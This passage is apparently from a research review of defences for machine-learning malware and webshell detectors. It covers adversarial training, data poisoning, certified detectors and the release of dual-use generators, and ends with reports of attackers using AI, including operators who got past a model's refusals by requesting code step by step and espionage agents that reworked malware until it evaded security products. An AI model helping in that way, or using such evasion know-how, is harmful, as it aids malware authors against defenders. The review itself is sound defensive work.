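Training on large pixel changes lowered ordinary detection by about 13 percentage points and gave no clear protection against MalGuise. MalGuise's success rate fell from 12.9% to 10.2%, but that drop is small compared with the variation between months, and two other versions of this training resulted in rates of 14.1% and 14.8%. Training on recent malware altered by MalGuise reduced its success rate to 5.1% with almost no loss of ordinary detection, though some of the monthly tests used fewer than 100 files.

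In the last row, Li and colleagues replaced the older malware with altered versions instead of keeping both, and the detector then missed more than two thirds of ordinary malware. This version also took 18.4 hours to prepare each month, compared with 0.76 hours when they altered only recent malware. They suggest running two detectors, each trained against one kind of change, and flagging a file if either detects malware. They have not tested this, and it could increase false alarms.

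### AutoRobust: training against a defined set of changes

Tsingenopoulos and colleagues developed AutoRobust, a method that starts from a list of changes an attacker can make and trains the detector only against those. They used it on a learned component of a commercial antivirus product. The component's input is a report of what a program did during 150 seconds in an isolated environment, including which files it opened and which commands it ran. The data came from 26,200 Windows programs, about a third of them benign and the rest from three malware families.

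In the inner search, a reinforcement-learning agent changes the report of a malicious program until the detector labels it benign or the agent reaches its limit of 1,000 or 2,000 changes. An average report has about 1,000 entries, so these limits are generous. The agent can add entries and replace most kinds of entry, but it can't remove any, because an attacker would usually have to rewrite the malware to do that. The detector then trains on both the original and altered reports, and the cycle repeats 15 times.

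The final test uses a new agent trained from scratch against the finished detector, because the old agent's samples resemble those the detector was trained on. The researchers tested two classifiers, one that separates malware from benign programs and one that also identifies the malware family.

| Classifier and training | Attack success, 1,000 changes | Attack success, 2,000 changes | Ordinary accuracy |
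|---|---|---|---|
| Malware or benign, no extra training | 73.8% | 80.2% | 99.0% |
| Malware or benign, gradient-based samples | 72.2% | 71.8% | 99.1% |
| Malware or benign, AutoRobust | 0.0% | 1.6% | 99.1% |
| Malware family, no extra training | 100% | 99.8% | 98.8% |
| Malware family, gradient-based samples | 99.5% | 99.8% | 98.8% |
| Malware family, AutoRobust | 0.0% | 0.5% | 98.8% |

The often-quoted fall from about 100% to about 0% is for the family classifier. The detector that decides whether a file is malicious started at 74% to 80%. Adversarial training with gradient-based samples barely helped either model, which fits the argument against using samples with impossible changes.

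AutoRobust also changed what the detectors relied on. Before training, ten changes were often enough to evade detection, and the malware detector gave heavy weight to the files a program touched. After training, it relied less on files and more on the commands a program ran. An attacker can easily rename a file, so this was probably a real improvement. The effect on false alarms is less clear, because the researchers report accuracy but no false positive rate. If a third of the test files were benign, an accuracy of 99.1% would allow a false positive rate as high as 2.7%.

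#### What the guarantee excludes

Tsingenopoulos and colleagues call a detector *p*-robust if the best possible attacker, using only the listed changes, fails with probability *p*. They prove that *p* equals one minus the average reward of the best attack policy, where a successful evasion earns 1 and a failure earns 0, which follows almost directly from the definition. Measuring *p* requires the best possible policy, but the experiment provides only the best one their agent learned, and a better agent might succeed more often. The near-zero figures are therefore strong experimental evidence, but not proof like that available for detectors designed to resist known kinds of change.

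The guarantee also covers only the listed changes. It does not cover attackers who rewrite the malware's source code, and *LLMalMorph* has since shown that language models can do much of this rewriting. It probably also doesn't cover malware that recognises the isolated environment and stays idle, since the resulting report would lack entries. The training programs came from only three malware families and had no network connection, so the reports may have missed some of their behaviour.

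The agent altered reports rather than programs. This took 45 hours, whereas building and running a program for every change would have taken about seven years on the researchers' equipment. The researchers checked a few of the changes by hand on running programs. Being able to alter reports gives defenders an advantage, because they need only reports that a real program could produce, while an attacker has to build the program.

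### ShellForge: learning from missed webshells

AutoRobust's authors could list the permitted changes to a structured report. No such list exists for a language model that can rewrite an entire webshell, so Ding let a generator look for the detector's weaknesses. From the detector's side, ShellForge works as follows:

1. The detector, which combines source text, syntax trees and file statistics, trains on FWOID.
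2. The generator writes new webshells, and the detector scores them.
3. Webshells that score below the threshold join the detector's training data with the label "malicious".
4. A language model turns each missed webshell into a harmless script with the same obfuscation. The rewrites that pass a second model's check join the training data as benign examples.
5. The detector trains again, the generator learns to favour the kinds of samples that evaded, and the next round begins.

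After six rounds, the process had collected 1,138 webshells and 1,090 harmless rewrites. The other 48 webshells presumably have no rewrite because the attempts failed the check.

The rewrites are the most useful part of the design, because a detector trained only on missed webshells might learn to classify heavily obfuscated code as malicious.

Training on the rewrites cut the share of harmless obfuscated scripts that the detector wrongly flagged from 86.24% to 2.02%. Ding reports that F1 on ordinary data fell from 0.9930 to 0.9805 and considers the drop worth accepting.

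#### Checking ShellForge's figures

Some of these figures don't fit the test sets that Ding describes. The 86.24% and 2.02% correspond exactly to 940 and 22 files out of 1,090, which is the size of both the "held-out" test set and the set of rewrites collected for training. The two sets are probably not identical, because the detector flagged 925 of the training rewrites before the extra training, not 940, and its F1 was 0.9930 in both tests, which suggests that Ding used the same detector. The sets may still overlap, and only a list of the files could settle how they are related.

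The main comparison, in which F1 rose from 0.681 to 0.981 over the six rounds, also seems to use two different tests. The first score is consistent with a test on all the collected webshells and rewrites, in which the detector caught 1,065 of 1,138 webshells and flagged 925 of 1,090 rewrites. The final score is consistent with a test on a tenth of the ordinary and collected data combined, in which the detector caught 604 of 614 webshells and flagged 14 of 703 benign scripts. About 83% of the files in the second test would be ordinary FWOID scripts, which the detector already classified well.

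The combined test still supports the claim that the rewrites helped. About 109 of its 703 benign scripts should be rewrites. Even if all 14 false alarms were rewrites, the detector would have flagged only about 13% of them, far below the original 85%. This estimate doesn't depend on the disputed set of 1,090, but it assumes Ding kept these test files out of training.

The reported drop in F1 on ordinary data is probably wrong. FWOID's test portion has about 500 webshells. With 19 errors, F1 would be at least 0.9806, and with 20 it would be at most 0.9804, so the reported 0.9805 is impossible. It exactly matches the score on the combined test, and Ding may have copied it from there. If every error in the combined test was on an ordinary script, F1 on ordinary data would be about 0.976, and if none was, it would not have dropped.

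It is also odd that the original detector caught 94% of webshells that were supposed to have evaded detection. Ding says the number of evasive samples fell quickly over the six rounds, so the first round should have supplied at least 190 of the 1,138 webshells. The original detector should have missed all of those, but it missed only 73 in total. Ding may have used a stricter threshold to select samples, or kept only some from the first round. Either way, the detector already caught most of these webshells, so the extra training mainly reduced false alarms.

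#### What ShellForge did not test

Without a survival rate, readers can't tell how many of the 1,138 "webshells" are broken scripts, which may be especially common among missed samples. If a webshell is broken, the detector could be training on two harmless scripts with the same obfuscation and opposite labels. It might learn to tell them apart by the coding style of the model that rewrote one of them. Ding could test for this by having that model also rewrite some webshells while keeping their harmful behaviour. A detector that relied on style would label these benign.

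All the difficult samples came from ShellForge's own generator. Three learned detectors besides Ding's also improved after training on them, reaching F1 scores between 0.899 and 0.943. But none of these detectors was then tested against a new generator, whereas AutoRobust's was. The low false positive rate also may not extend to commercial PHP software. Ren and colleagues found that detectors trained on one kind of obfuscation still mistook obfuscation for malice when the test scripts used another kind.

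### Training with only a few real samples

Defenders most need generated samples when a new malware family appears and they have few files to learn from. Rullo simulated this with 57 Windows families. For each family, Rullo trained MalConv on five of its files and many from the other families, then tested it on the family's ten newest files. MalConv detected 510 of the 570 test files and missed at least one in 23 of the 57 families.

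Phantomware, Rullo's method, adds artificial feature vectors instead of programs. It starts with the vector *g* of a benign file and moves it towards the new family:

*m* = *g* + αΔ.

Here Δ is the direction that best separates the family's known files from benign ones, and α sets how far to move. The detector learns to label *m* as malicious. Rullo chooses benign files that lie near the family or at the outer edge of the benign group, where evasive malware might appear. With 50 such vectors per family, the number of new variants caught rose from 510 to 558, and using 500 vectors did no better.

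The improvement came with more false alarms, as the retrained versions wrongly flagged between 1% and 8% of benign files, compared with less than 1% for the original detector. Rullo doesn't compare the versions at the same false positive rate, so lowering the original detector's threshold might have produced some of the 48 extra detections without Phantomware. The retrained detectors also caught 1,886 of 1,961 adversarial samples, but these had been made against the original MalConv, and no attack targeted the retrained versions directly.

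Rullo also trained MalConv on adversarial programs from 11 attack techniques. Overall detection was similar, but Phantomware did better in five families. False positive rates exceeded 10% in three families. Running all 11 techniques took about 655 minutes per family, compared with six for Phantomware, even though Rullo didn't check whether the programs still worked.

The number of adversarial programs did not reliably predict how much they improved the detector. For one family, five samples from one technique let the detector catch all ten new variants, while 49 from another let it catch only four. The 49 samples closely resembled the original files, so they added little information. With only five files available, the detector guiding the search may also barely recognise the family.

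Labelled examples are also scarce for SQL injection, an attack in which text sent to a website changes the commands the site sends to its database. *Learning from Few Samples* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trains a language model and a detector together in a system called GANGRL-LLM. Unlike ShellForge, which rewards its generator for evading the detector, GANGRL-LLM rewards its generator when the detector recognises the output as malicious. This should produce more typical attacks, which can help when a detector has seen very few examples. It is less useful for finding weaknesses, because it does not reward attacks that the detector misses.

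GANGRL-LLM handles doubtful samples more cautiously than ShellForge. It labels generated text "unknown" rather than "malicious", so a failed attack isn't mislabeled as a real one. The detector uses the unknown samples only to learn the difference between code and artificial vectors that imitate it. It also reduces the weight of the detector's reward over time to keep training stable. Ma, Liu and colleagues report that both the generator and the detector improved. However, they used another language model to rate the generated attacks, and a good rating doesn't prove that an attack would work on a database.

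### Poisoning through mislabelled samples

Generated samples can seriously harm a detector if they enter its training data with the wrong labels. Košťál and Jureček used their AdvMal-TF files to simulate a company that labels new files with an existing detector. If that detector misses an adversarial sample, the company adds the sample to the training data as benign. This is a form of data poisoning (corrupting a model through its training data), but it can happen without anyone attacking the training process.

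The researchers trained 99 classifiers on each part of the dataset, varying the number of adversarial files and the share with wrong labels. On the family-labelled part, a classifier trained without adversarial files missed 26.1% of adversarial test files. A classifier trained on data containing 0.5% mislabelled adversarial files missed 92.8%. F1 on ordinary files stayed at 0.996, so testing only on those files would not have revealed the problem. A defender would also need a separate test set of adversarial files with reliable labels.

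Such a small share can matter because ordinary training data probably contains few files that resemble the altered ones, so the mislabelled files may be almost the only training examples in that part of feature space. The size of the effect may still be unusual, because the family-labelled data was so narrow that a classifier trained on it caught only 27.5% of malware in the type-labelled part. The poisoned training files and the adversarial test files also came from the same generators.

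On the family-labelled part of the dataset, adding adversarial files to the training data generally reduced evasion when at most 10% of those files had wrong labels, and increased it when 20% or more did. On the more varied type-labelled part, where the evasion rate started at 72.9%, adding them still reduced evasion when 20% had wrong labels. Košťál and Jureček ran this experiment before removing faulty generator outputs from the dataset, but they expect the effect on the results to be minor.

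Waiting before assigning labels, as Joyce and colleagues did for EMBER2024, reduces this risk. If they had relied on first-day scans, they would have labeled their whole challenge set benign.

Altered benign files may also weaken a detector. In *Effectiveness of Adversarial Benign and Malware Examples in Evasion and Poisoning Attacks*, Kozák and Jureček (2025) reversed several generators so that they made harmless programs look malicious. When altered files from all the generators made up 10% of the training data, the classifier caught 83.88% of malware if the added files were benign and 86.07% if they were malicious, both at a 1% false positive rate. They don't explain how they labelled the added files, so wrong labels may not be the cause of the gap. In smaller experiments with one generator at a time, neither kind of file consistently reduced detection more than the other, and some of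 the altered training sets gave slightly better detection than the clean one.

If ShellForge's checking model accepts a rewrite that is still harmful, a working webshell would enter the training data labelled as benign. Ding reports no error rate for this check. If the limits from the family-labelled Windows data also applied to PHP, about 280 of the 1,090 rewrites (roughly a quarter) would have to be harmful before wrong labels reached the 20% level that increased evasion. Running a random sample of the rewrites in an isolated environment would show whether the error rate is close to a quarter.

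## Detectors built to resist known kinds of change

Adversarial training can show only that a detector withstood the attacks someone tried. Some detectors instead come with a proof that no change of a stated kind can stop a flagged file from being flagged. Such a proof for a particular file is called a robustness certificate. *RS-Del* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023) defines it as a guarantee that the detector gives the same verdict on every file in a neighbourhood of the original, such as every file within 100 byte edits of it.

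A certificate guarantees that a verdict is stable, but the verdict may still be wrong. If a detector misses a malicious file, a certificate may guarantee that the detector will miss the altered versions too. A detector that flags every file can certify every verdict. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test files that the detector both labels correctly and certifies.

### Monotone detectors

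Suppose an attacker's changes can raise a file's features but never lower them, and the detector's score never falls when a feature rises. Such a score is monotone. Let φ(*z*) be the feature vector of a flagged file *z*, *s* the score and *t* the threshold. If the attacker turns *z* into *z*′, every feature of *z*′ is at least as high as before, so

*s*(φ(*z*′)) ≥ *s*(φ(*z*)) ≥ *t*,

and the detector still flags the file. The proof puts no limit on the amount of change or on what the attacker knows. This suits malware, because an attacker can add megabytes to a program without anyone noticing.

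The simplest monotone detector is a weighted sum with no negative weights. The detector in the earlier example scored a file 3*a* + *b* − 2*c* and flagged it at 2 or more. The malicious file (1, 1, 0) scored 4, and it evaded detection once the attacker raised *c* to 3, which also raised *b* to 4. If the weight of *c* is 0 instead of −2, the same change raises the score from 4 to 7.

A monotone detector can no longer use evidence that a file is benign. For example, a harmless program with features (1, 1, 5) scores −6 with the original detector but 4 with the monotone one, the same as the malicious file. A more elaborate monotone function would not help. The harmless program has at least as much of every feature as the malicious one, so any monotone detector that flags the malicious program must also flag the harmless one.

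Fleshman, Raff and colleagues (2018), in *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks*, applied the idea to MalConv by making its weights non-negative. They altered 1,000 malicious programs by appending content chosen with full knowledge of the network. The ordinary version missed 95.4% of the altered programs, and the non-negative version missed 0.6%. On unaltered files, the change lowered accuracy from 94.1% to 89.4% and recall from 97.2% to 88.8%, so the non-negative version missed four times as much malware.

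The 0.6% should have been zero. MalConv fills the unused space after a short file with a special padding value, and both networks had learned to treat padding as a slight sign that a file was malicious, probably because malware in the training data was smaller on average. Appended content replaced some of the padding, which lowered a feature that was supposed only to rise. Random bytes worked as well as carefully chosen ones. As a simple fix, Fleshman and colleagues suggest making the padding carry no signal.

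In *Certified Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-based Malware Detectors via (De)Randomized Smoothing*, Gibert, Le and colleagues (2024) could not replicate the non-negative MalConv results and had no public code or trained model to work from. *Defending Malware Classification Networks Against Adversarial Perturbations with Non-Negative Weight Restrictions* (2018) tested softer limits on the weights to recover accuracy, but the proof above does not apply to a network that allows negative weights.

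### What monotonicity costs on Android

*More Is Never Less* (Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro, 2026) gives the most thorough measurement of what a detector loses in exchange for this resistance. Its detector, MalSets, uses a text encoder and a small neural network to turn each feature of an app, such as a permission or a web address, into a list of numbers, then keeps the highest number in each position. An ordinary neural network adds the lists instead, which lets benign features cancel malicious ones. If a malicious feature has the values (5, 0) and an attacker adds a benign one with (−4, 2), the sum is (1, 2), but the maximum is (5, 2). Adding features can never lower the maximum, so only the final scoring step has to be monotone.

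Herzog and colleagues used 224,965 apps from Google Play. They trained the detectors on apps from 2021, updated them each month with 400 newly labelled apps, and reported results for 30 months up to the end of 2024. Five attacks inserted as many as 100 pieces of benign code into each malicious app. The attack with full access to the detector succeeded 96.4% of the time on average against non-monotone detectors, but none of the five attacks succeeded against the fully monotone ones.

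| Design | F1, unconstrained | F1, monotone | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| MalSets | 48.1% | 38.4% | 20% |
| Linear model | 30.5% | 23.6% | 23% |
| Decision trees | 38.1% | 23.9% | 37% |
| Neural network | 37.5% | 13.1% | 65% |

These figures are for unaltered apps. When the attacker altered every malicious app, and the altered apps also entered the monthly training data, the unconstrained version of MalSets fell to 36.7% or 30.3%, depending on how heavily the attacker altered each app. MalSets stayed at 38.4%. Monotonicity improved the result by 2 to 8 points when every malware author attacked, but lowered it by about 10 when none did. A defender who expects only a few such attacks would probably do better with the unconstrained version.

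Using more features improved the monotone detector but did not reduce its relative loss in F1 compared with the unconstrained version. When Herzog and colleagues limited the MalSets design to 10,000 chosen features, F1 fell from 38.4% to 35.0% for the monotone version and from 48.1% to 42.9% for the unconstrained one. The relative loss was therefore 18% with 10,000 features and 20% with all of them. Extra features probably help the monotone version partly because a harmless app is then less likely to contain every feature of a malicious one. The published figures suggest that 32% of malware overlapped with a harmless app in this way with 10,000 features, and 3% with all of them.

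### ERDALT: learning which features an attacker can lower

Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025), in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, argue that every robust detector is a monotone one in disguise. If a detector resists a given set of changes, it can take the form of a preprocessing step followed by a monotone function. To see why, let the preprocessing step output the detector's own verdict, with 1 for malicious and 0 for benign. Robustness means that the permitted changes never turn a 1 into a 0, so the attacker can only raise this one feature. Passing it on unchanged is a monotone function. (The published proof ranks files by score and assumes that permitted changes never lower it, which the paper's definition of robustness doesn't require. Using verdicts avoids the problem.)

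This result shows that suitable preprocessing exists whenever a good robust detector does, but not how to find it. Gimenez and colleagues built the ERDALT framework to learn it from pairs of original and altered programs. Suppose attackers can swap one Windows function for an equivalent one. If a program calls the first function three times and never calls the second, two swaps change its counts from (3, 0) to (1, 2). A monotone detector that relies on the first count may miss the altered program because that count has fallen. The total is still 3, so a detector can safely use it.

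Each swap changes the features by δ = (−1, 1). ERDALT trains a linear layer *L*, which can only add and subtract weighted features, so that *L*(δ) is not negative for any change in its examples. A monotone network then scores the output. Because *L* is linear, the effects of successive changes add up:

*L*(φ(*z*′)) − *L*(φ(*z*)) = Σ *L*(δ<sub>*i*</sub>) ≥ 0.

This is a proof only if training covers every δ that an attacker can produce. In the experiments, ERDALT learned from 1,033 altered programs. The same kind of change can affect different programs differently, for example through side-effect features, so the list of possible δs may never be complete. Training also penalises negative outputs without strictly ruling them out. Gimenez and colleagues therefore call the practical version only empirically robust.

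They tested it on malware families absent from the training data, then ran eight attacks on 200 malicious programs that each detector had caught. The last column gives the share of these programs that the detector still caught under every attack.

| Detector, using EMBER features | ROC area | Never evaded |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.916 | 82.0% |
| Monotone network | 0.874 | 71.5% |
| ERDALT | 0.930 | 96.0% |
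| ERDALT with adversarial training | 0.855 | 100% |
| Random forest | 0.962 | 81.0% |
| Random forest with adversarial training | 0.976 | about 95% |
| Random forest with feature selection | 0.952 | 100% |

The monotone network without the learned layer was easier to evade than the ordinary one. EMBER's features include the proportion of each byte value, which an attacker can lower by adding other bytes, so the assumption behind monotonicity was false for these features.

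The method in the last row simply discards every feature whose value fell in any of the example attacks. With a random forest, it beat ERDALT on both measures. It has no proof of robustness either, because a random forest isn't monotone. With 200 programs, even a perfect result is compatible with a true evasion rate of up to 1.5%, and each attack had only 60 seconds per program.

Gimenez and colleagues also hand-picked 40 features whose values an attacker would struggle to lower without the malware's source code. No attack evaded a monotone network that used these features, and here the proof does apply as long as the attacker has no source code. But the network's area under the ROC curve was only 0.69, compared with 0.5 for random guessing.

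### Randomised smoothing

Smoothing allows features to move in any direction but limits the size of the change. In randomised smoothing, the detector makes many randomly altered copies of a file, classifies each one and takes a vote. The method in *RS-Del* deletes each byte with a fixed probability *p*. If an attacker replaces *r* bytes, the deletions remove all of them with probability *p*<sup>*r*</sup>, and what remains is exactly what the same deletions would have left of the original. In the worst case, every other malicious vote switches. If a share μ of the original's copies voted malicious, the share for the altered file is therefore at least

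μ − (1 − *p*<sup>*r*</sup>).

Suppose *p* is 99.5%, so that a copy of a one-megabyte program keeps about 5,000 bytes, and the classifier labels 98% of the copies malicious. If the attacker replaces 128 bytes, *p*<sup>*r*</sup> is about 0.53. The classifier still labels at least 51% of the copies malicious, so the majority vote doesn't change. Huang and colleagues extend the proof to inserted and deleted bytes. They reached a certified accuracy of 91% for up to 128 edits with MalConv as the underlying classifier.

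The detector can't classify every possible copy, so it estimates μ from a sample of roughly 1,000. The certificate therefore holds only with high probability, and the method abstains when the vote is too close. Ponte and colleagues say about 4,000 copies are needed per file, and they left certified accuracy out of EXE-Bench because they lacked the computing power. The protection is also narrow, since common attacks on Windows detectors add thousands of bytes.

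*Towards Certified Malware Detection* (Giri, Nicolazzo and colleagues, 2026) applies smoothing to EMBER features instead of bytes. Each copy of a file's features loses some groups of features and has random noise added to others. In the paper's worked example, the detector classifies 90 of 100 copies as malicious, which gives a certified radius of 0.23, measured as distance in feature space. Unless the features are rescaled, adding one item to anything the detector counts moves a file by 1, well beyond that radius.

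A more serious problem with this certificate is that the formula for its radius comes from a theorem about noise added to every feature, but this method adds noise to only about a tenth of the features it keeps. For example, a classifier might flag a file only if one particular feature is below a cut-off, and the file's value might be just under that cut-off. Most noisy copies of the file leave that feature unchanged, so the classifier would flag nearly all of them. A small increase in the feature, still within the "certified" radius, could then stop the classifier from flagging most of the copies.

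The experiments with real files don't show much benefit either. After a tool rewrote the malware's code, the unprotected classifier still caught 99.80% and the smoothed one 99.86%. A clear gap appeared only when Giri and colleagues also disturbed the feature vectors artificially, much as they had when training the smoothed classifier.

### De-randomised smoothing

De-randomised smoothing replaces the random copies with fixed pieces of the file. The detector classifies each piece separately and takes a vote, which it can count exactly rather than estimate statistically.

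Suppose a file has 12 pieces, of which 9 vote malicious and 3 benign. If a change can affect at most 2 pieces, the worst outcome is that two malicious votes switch. The vote is then 7 to 5, and the verdict stands. Three switched votes would produce a tie, which Gibert and colleagues count as malicious. Four would make it 5 to 7, and the file could evade detection. In general, with *n*<sub>*m*</sub> malicious votes and *n*<sub>*b*</sub> benign ones, a verdict of malicious is safe against changes to Δ pieces if

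*n*<sub>*m*</sub> ≥ *n*<sub>*b*</sub> + 2Δ.

The guarantee depends on how many pieces a change affects, not how many bytes. With 512-byte pieces, overwriting one continuous block of 1,024 bytes affects at most three pieces, so the example file is safe. Changing one byte in each of four pieces is outside the guarantee.

Inserted content adds votes without switching existing ones, so the margin only has to be Δ instead of 2Δ. The detector first pads each section of the program to a whole number of pieces so that an insertion doesn't shift everything after it. Adding six benign pieces to the example file would tie the vote at 9 to 9 and leave it classified as malicious, but adding a seventh would get it classified as benign. Adding 13 benign pieces would do the same for a file whose 12 original pieces all vote malicious.

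The table shows the certified accuracy that Gibert and colleagues measured for MalConvGCT, a relative of MalConv, with 1,024-byte pieces.

| Size of change, as a share of the file | Overwritten | Inserted |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95.5% | 96.3% |
| 10% | 93.8% | 95.5% |
| 30% | 80.9% | 92.9% |
| 50% | 0% | 87.5% |
| 90% | – | 48.0% |
| 100% | – | 0% |

These guarantees cover changes far larger than 128 bytes, and providing them lowered this network's ordinary accuracy only slightly, from 96.7% to 96.5%. Gibert and colleagues put the typical drop at about two percentage points, but it was sometimes much larger. Another network, AvastConv, fell from 98.4% to about 87% on the validation files, though only to 95–96% on the test files.

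The benefit of voting on pieces also varied between models. Against an attack that combined several kinds of change, MalConv caught 33.0% of 500 malicious programs when it read whole files and 85.2% when it voted on pieces. For MalConvGCT, the figures were 81.0% and 83.0%. RS-Del, which smooths MalConv by randomly deleting bytes, caught 66.0%, but Gibert and colleagues report a deletion probability of only 3%. At that setting, the bound given earlier can't certify robustness to even one replaced byte, so the comparison may be unfair to RS-Del.

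De-randomised smoothing takes little compute because each piece is small, and the fastest detectors in EXE-Bench used it. But certifiable detectors did poorly against injected content, which kept them below the two leaders in the overall ranking. Ponte and colleagues attribute this weakness to the vote itself. Material copied from benign programs fills whole pieces, so those pieces look benign.

### Attackers who make other changes

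An attacker can violate the assumptions of a proof. For example, they can double the size of a file to get it past a voting detector. A monotone detector stops this but may fail if the attacker removes or disguises the features that count against a file. Herzog and colleagues exclude removal and obfuscation from their guarantee, and Fleshman and colleagues exclude packing, which compresses or encrypts a program's contents.

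Fleshman and colleagues argue that the defence is still worthwhile because it forces attackers to use more difficult methods. This argument was stronger in 2018, when rewriting a program took skilled work. Language models can now do much of that work, but many of the variants in *LLMalMorph* no longer behaved like the original, so rewriting is still harder than appending content.

Defenders could limit the loss of accuracy by running a monotone detector alongside an ordinary one. Fleshman and colleagues propose switching to the protected network when there are signs of an attack, but an attacker could try to avoid triggering the switch. Flagging a file whenever either detector flags it would be safer. The proof would still hold for everything the monotone detector catches, and the ordinary detector would catch additional files. However, the combined system would raise the false alarms of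 both detectors, so each would need a stricter threshold.

### Would these methods work on webshells?

None of these studies tested webshells. Their malware experiments used Windows programs or Android apps, and the guarantees would be weaker for PHP. Gimenez and colleagues can treat some features as hard to lower because people who buy Windows malware may not have its source code. A webshell is source code, so anyone who has the file can delete or rewrite any part of it. For example, an attacker can lower the count of calls to risky functions by computing the functions' names while the script runs.

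Certificates based on byte edits make little sense for very short scripts. An attacker can turn a 100-byte webshell into any harmless script of the same length with at most 100 replacements, so a detector that labels both correctly can't have a certificate for 128 edits on either. In longer files, renaming a variable throughout the code can affect almost every piece, which would exhaust the margin of a voting detector even though the script still does the same thing.

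Monotone detection looks more promising for malicious code hidden in a large harmless file, such as the single line that Gao and colleagues found in a long file of interface text. Adding harmless text could never lower that line's score. The chunk-based method of Neupane and colleagues is already partly monotone. It flags a file if a language model flags any chunk, so text added at the end can't clear a file that has a flagged chunk earlier on. Text inserted near the beginning could still clear the file, because it moves the boundaries between chunks. Splitting the file between functions instead of at fixed lengths might prevent this. The drawback would again be false alarms, because a single suspicious-looking chunk would be enough to flag a large plugin, however harmless the rest looked.

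## Dual-use risks and the release of samples and generators

Testing these defences on webshells would require evasive webshells and probably a generator to make new ones. Attackers could use both, which makes the work dual-use, and anyone who does it has to decide how much to publish.

### What a project can release

The possible outputs of a project differ greatly in how much they would help an attacker.

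| Output | What defenders gain | What attackers gain |
|---|---|---|
| Findings, such as evasion rates | Knowledge of which designs fail and why | Hints about where to look, especially if a finding names a product |
| Feature vectors | Data for training and comparing classifiers | Little, because a vector cannot run |
| Harmless rewrites of webshells | A test for false alarms on obfuscated code | Examples of obfuscation without the malicious part |
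| Working samples | Tests on real files | Usable tools, until scanners recognise them |
| Generator code | Fresh samples for testing new detectors | Fresh samples for evading any detector they can query |
| Trained generators | The same, without the cost of training | The same, with less skill and computing power |

A published sample helps attackers for a limited time, because antivirus companies can get a copy and write a signature for it. A generator can keep producing files that those companies haven't seen. It also stays useful to defenders for longer, since they can use it to test later detectors.

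Harmless rewrites carry little risk if the researchers run each one in isolation before release to confirm that the harmful behaviour is gone.

The risk from a trained generator depends on what it learned. An attacker would gain almost nothing from AMG's agent, which did worse than random choice against commercial antivirus engines. A language model trained to write evasive webshells is more worrying. It would probably not refuse requests, and its makers could not withdraw it once other people had copies.

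### Four release decisions

| Project | Open to anyone | Restricted or withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Pierazzi and colleagues | The paper | Code and data, in a private repository that researchers can ask to join |
| MalwareTotal | The paper | Generator code, which its developers have shared on request |
| AdvMal-TF | Altered programs and their detection scores | Names of the antivirus vendors |
| EMBER2024 | Hashes, labels, feature vectors and 14 trained classifiers | The original files |

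Researchers can still scrutinize a generator kept in a private repository. Scano and colleagues, for example, repaired and retested the Android generator by Pierazzi and colleagues. Without access, such checks may be impossible. Pierazzi and colleagues say they could not properly re-evaluate an earlier Android generator because its code was unavailable and its paper lacked the necessary details. But access on request works only if someone keeps answering the requests, perhaps for years.

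MalwareTotal's developers gave their code to Košťál and Jureček, who used a modified version to help build the AdvMal-TF dataset. Two configurations of the modified generator produced 24,253 of the dataset's 77,943 programs, or 31%. Anyone can now download a large sample of the modified generator's output, although the generator is not public. Developers who share a generator on request should therefore agree with the recipient on what happens to its output.

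Releasing the almost 78,000 malicious programs in AdvMal-TF was probably less dangerous than it sounds. The originals came from public malware repositories, and most leading antivirus products resisted the altered versions. Košťál and Jureček also uploaded files to VirusTotal when it had no recent scan of them, which gave antivirus companies a chance to obtain them. But some engines were easy to evade, and attackers can use the published scores as easily as researchers can to find the most evasive files. Leaving out the vendors' names makes it harder to match those files to a particular target. The paper has no section on ethics, so readers cannot tell how the researchers weighed these risks.

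EMBER2024 contains no malware, but its trained classifiers give attackers free targets to inspect and query without limit. Three of the six generator configurations behind AdvMal-TF were trained by attacking the classifier from the original EMBER project, and a fourth attacked the EMBER2024 classifier. The practical benefit to attackers is limited because samples made against EMBER transferred poorly to leading products.

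Joyce and colleagues say they are legally unable to provide some files, including the benign ones. Sharing copies of commercial software raises copyright problems that sharing malware usually does not. Copyright is less of an obstacle for webshell research because many PHP projects have open-source licences, but it still affects the commercial obfuscated scripts that cause false alarms.

Some projects disarm their samples before release. According to Joyce and colleagues, SOREL-20M was the first large labelled dataset to publish disarmed malicious Windows programs. Disarming would work less well for webshells, because a script is plain text and an attacker could often find and undo a small change that stops it from running.

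### How attackers use AI to write and vary malware

The main evidence comes from companies that run AI models and investigate the accounts they ban. OpenAI's *Operation "ScopeCreep"* (2025) describes a Russian-speaking actor who used ChatGPT to develop and refine Windows malware. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (October 2025) describes accounts linked to Russian-speaking criminal groups that wanted help with password stealers and features to evade detection. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Bans Accounts Tied To China, Russia, North Korea*, such operators asked for code step by step after the model blocked direct requests. OpenAI concluded at the time that most offenders were using AI to speed up old methods, not gaining new abilities. Microsoft's *Extortion and ransomware drive over half of cyberattacks* (2025) also describes criminals using AI to develop malware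 faster.

AI has already helped less skilled people make malware. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) describes a criminal with only basic coding skills who sold AI-generated ransomware.

Some malware queries a language model while it runs. LameHug, which Ukraine's computer emergency response team reported in July 2025, contained plain-language descriptions of its tasks and sent them to an open-weight model (one that anyone can download), which turned them into commands. Gianpaolo Russo of the US research organisation MITRE explained in Infosecurity Magazine's *MITRE* that a scanner would find no malicious code in the file. He considered the operation fairly primitive because human operators had scripted all the decisions.

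The November 2025 edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* describes malware in active operations that used AI to change its behaviour while running. The May 2026 edition lists four malware families that use AI to avoid detection. Two request new or obfuscated code from a model. The other two, which Russian-linked attackers used against Ukrainian organisations, contain harmless decoy code written by a model. One of them checks the computer's daylight-saving status in 32 places, apparently to look like an ordinary administration script. The other has comments that identify the unused code as filler, which helps analysts. Google calls such uses "often experimental".

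Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, describes a more advanced case. A Russian espionage group had AI agents check whether security products detected its malware. If a product did, the agents altered and rebuilt the malware until it went undetected, then prepared it for use. Academic generators run the same loop, and this group built its own. Anthropic gives no success rate for the loop, and says that attackers can now, "at least in theory", get past detections faster than defenders can develop them.

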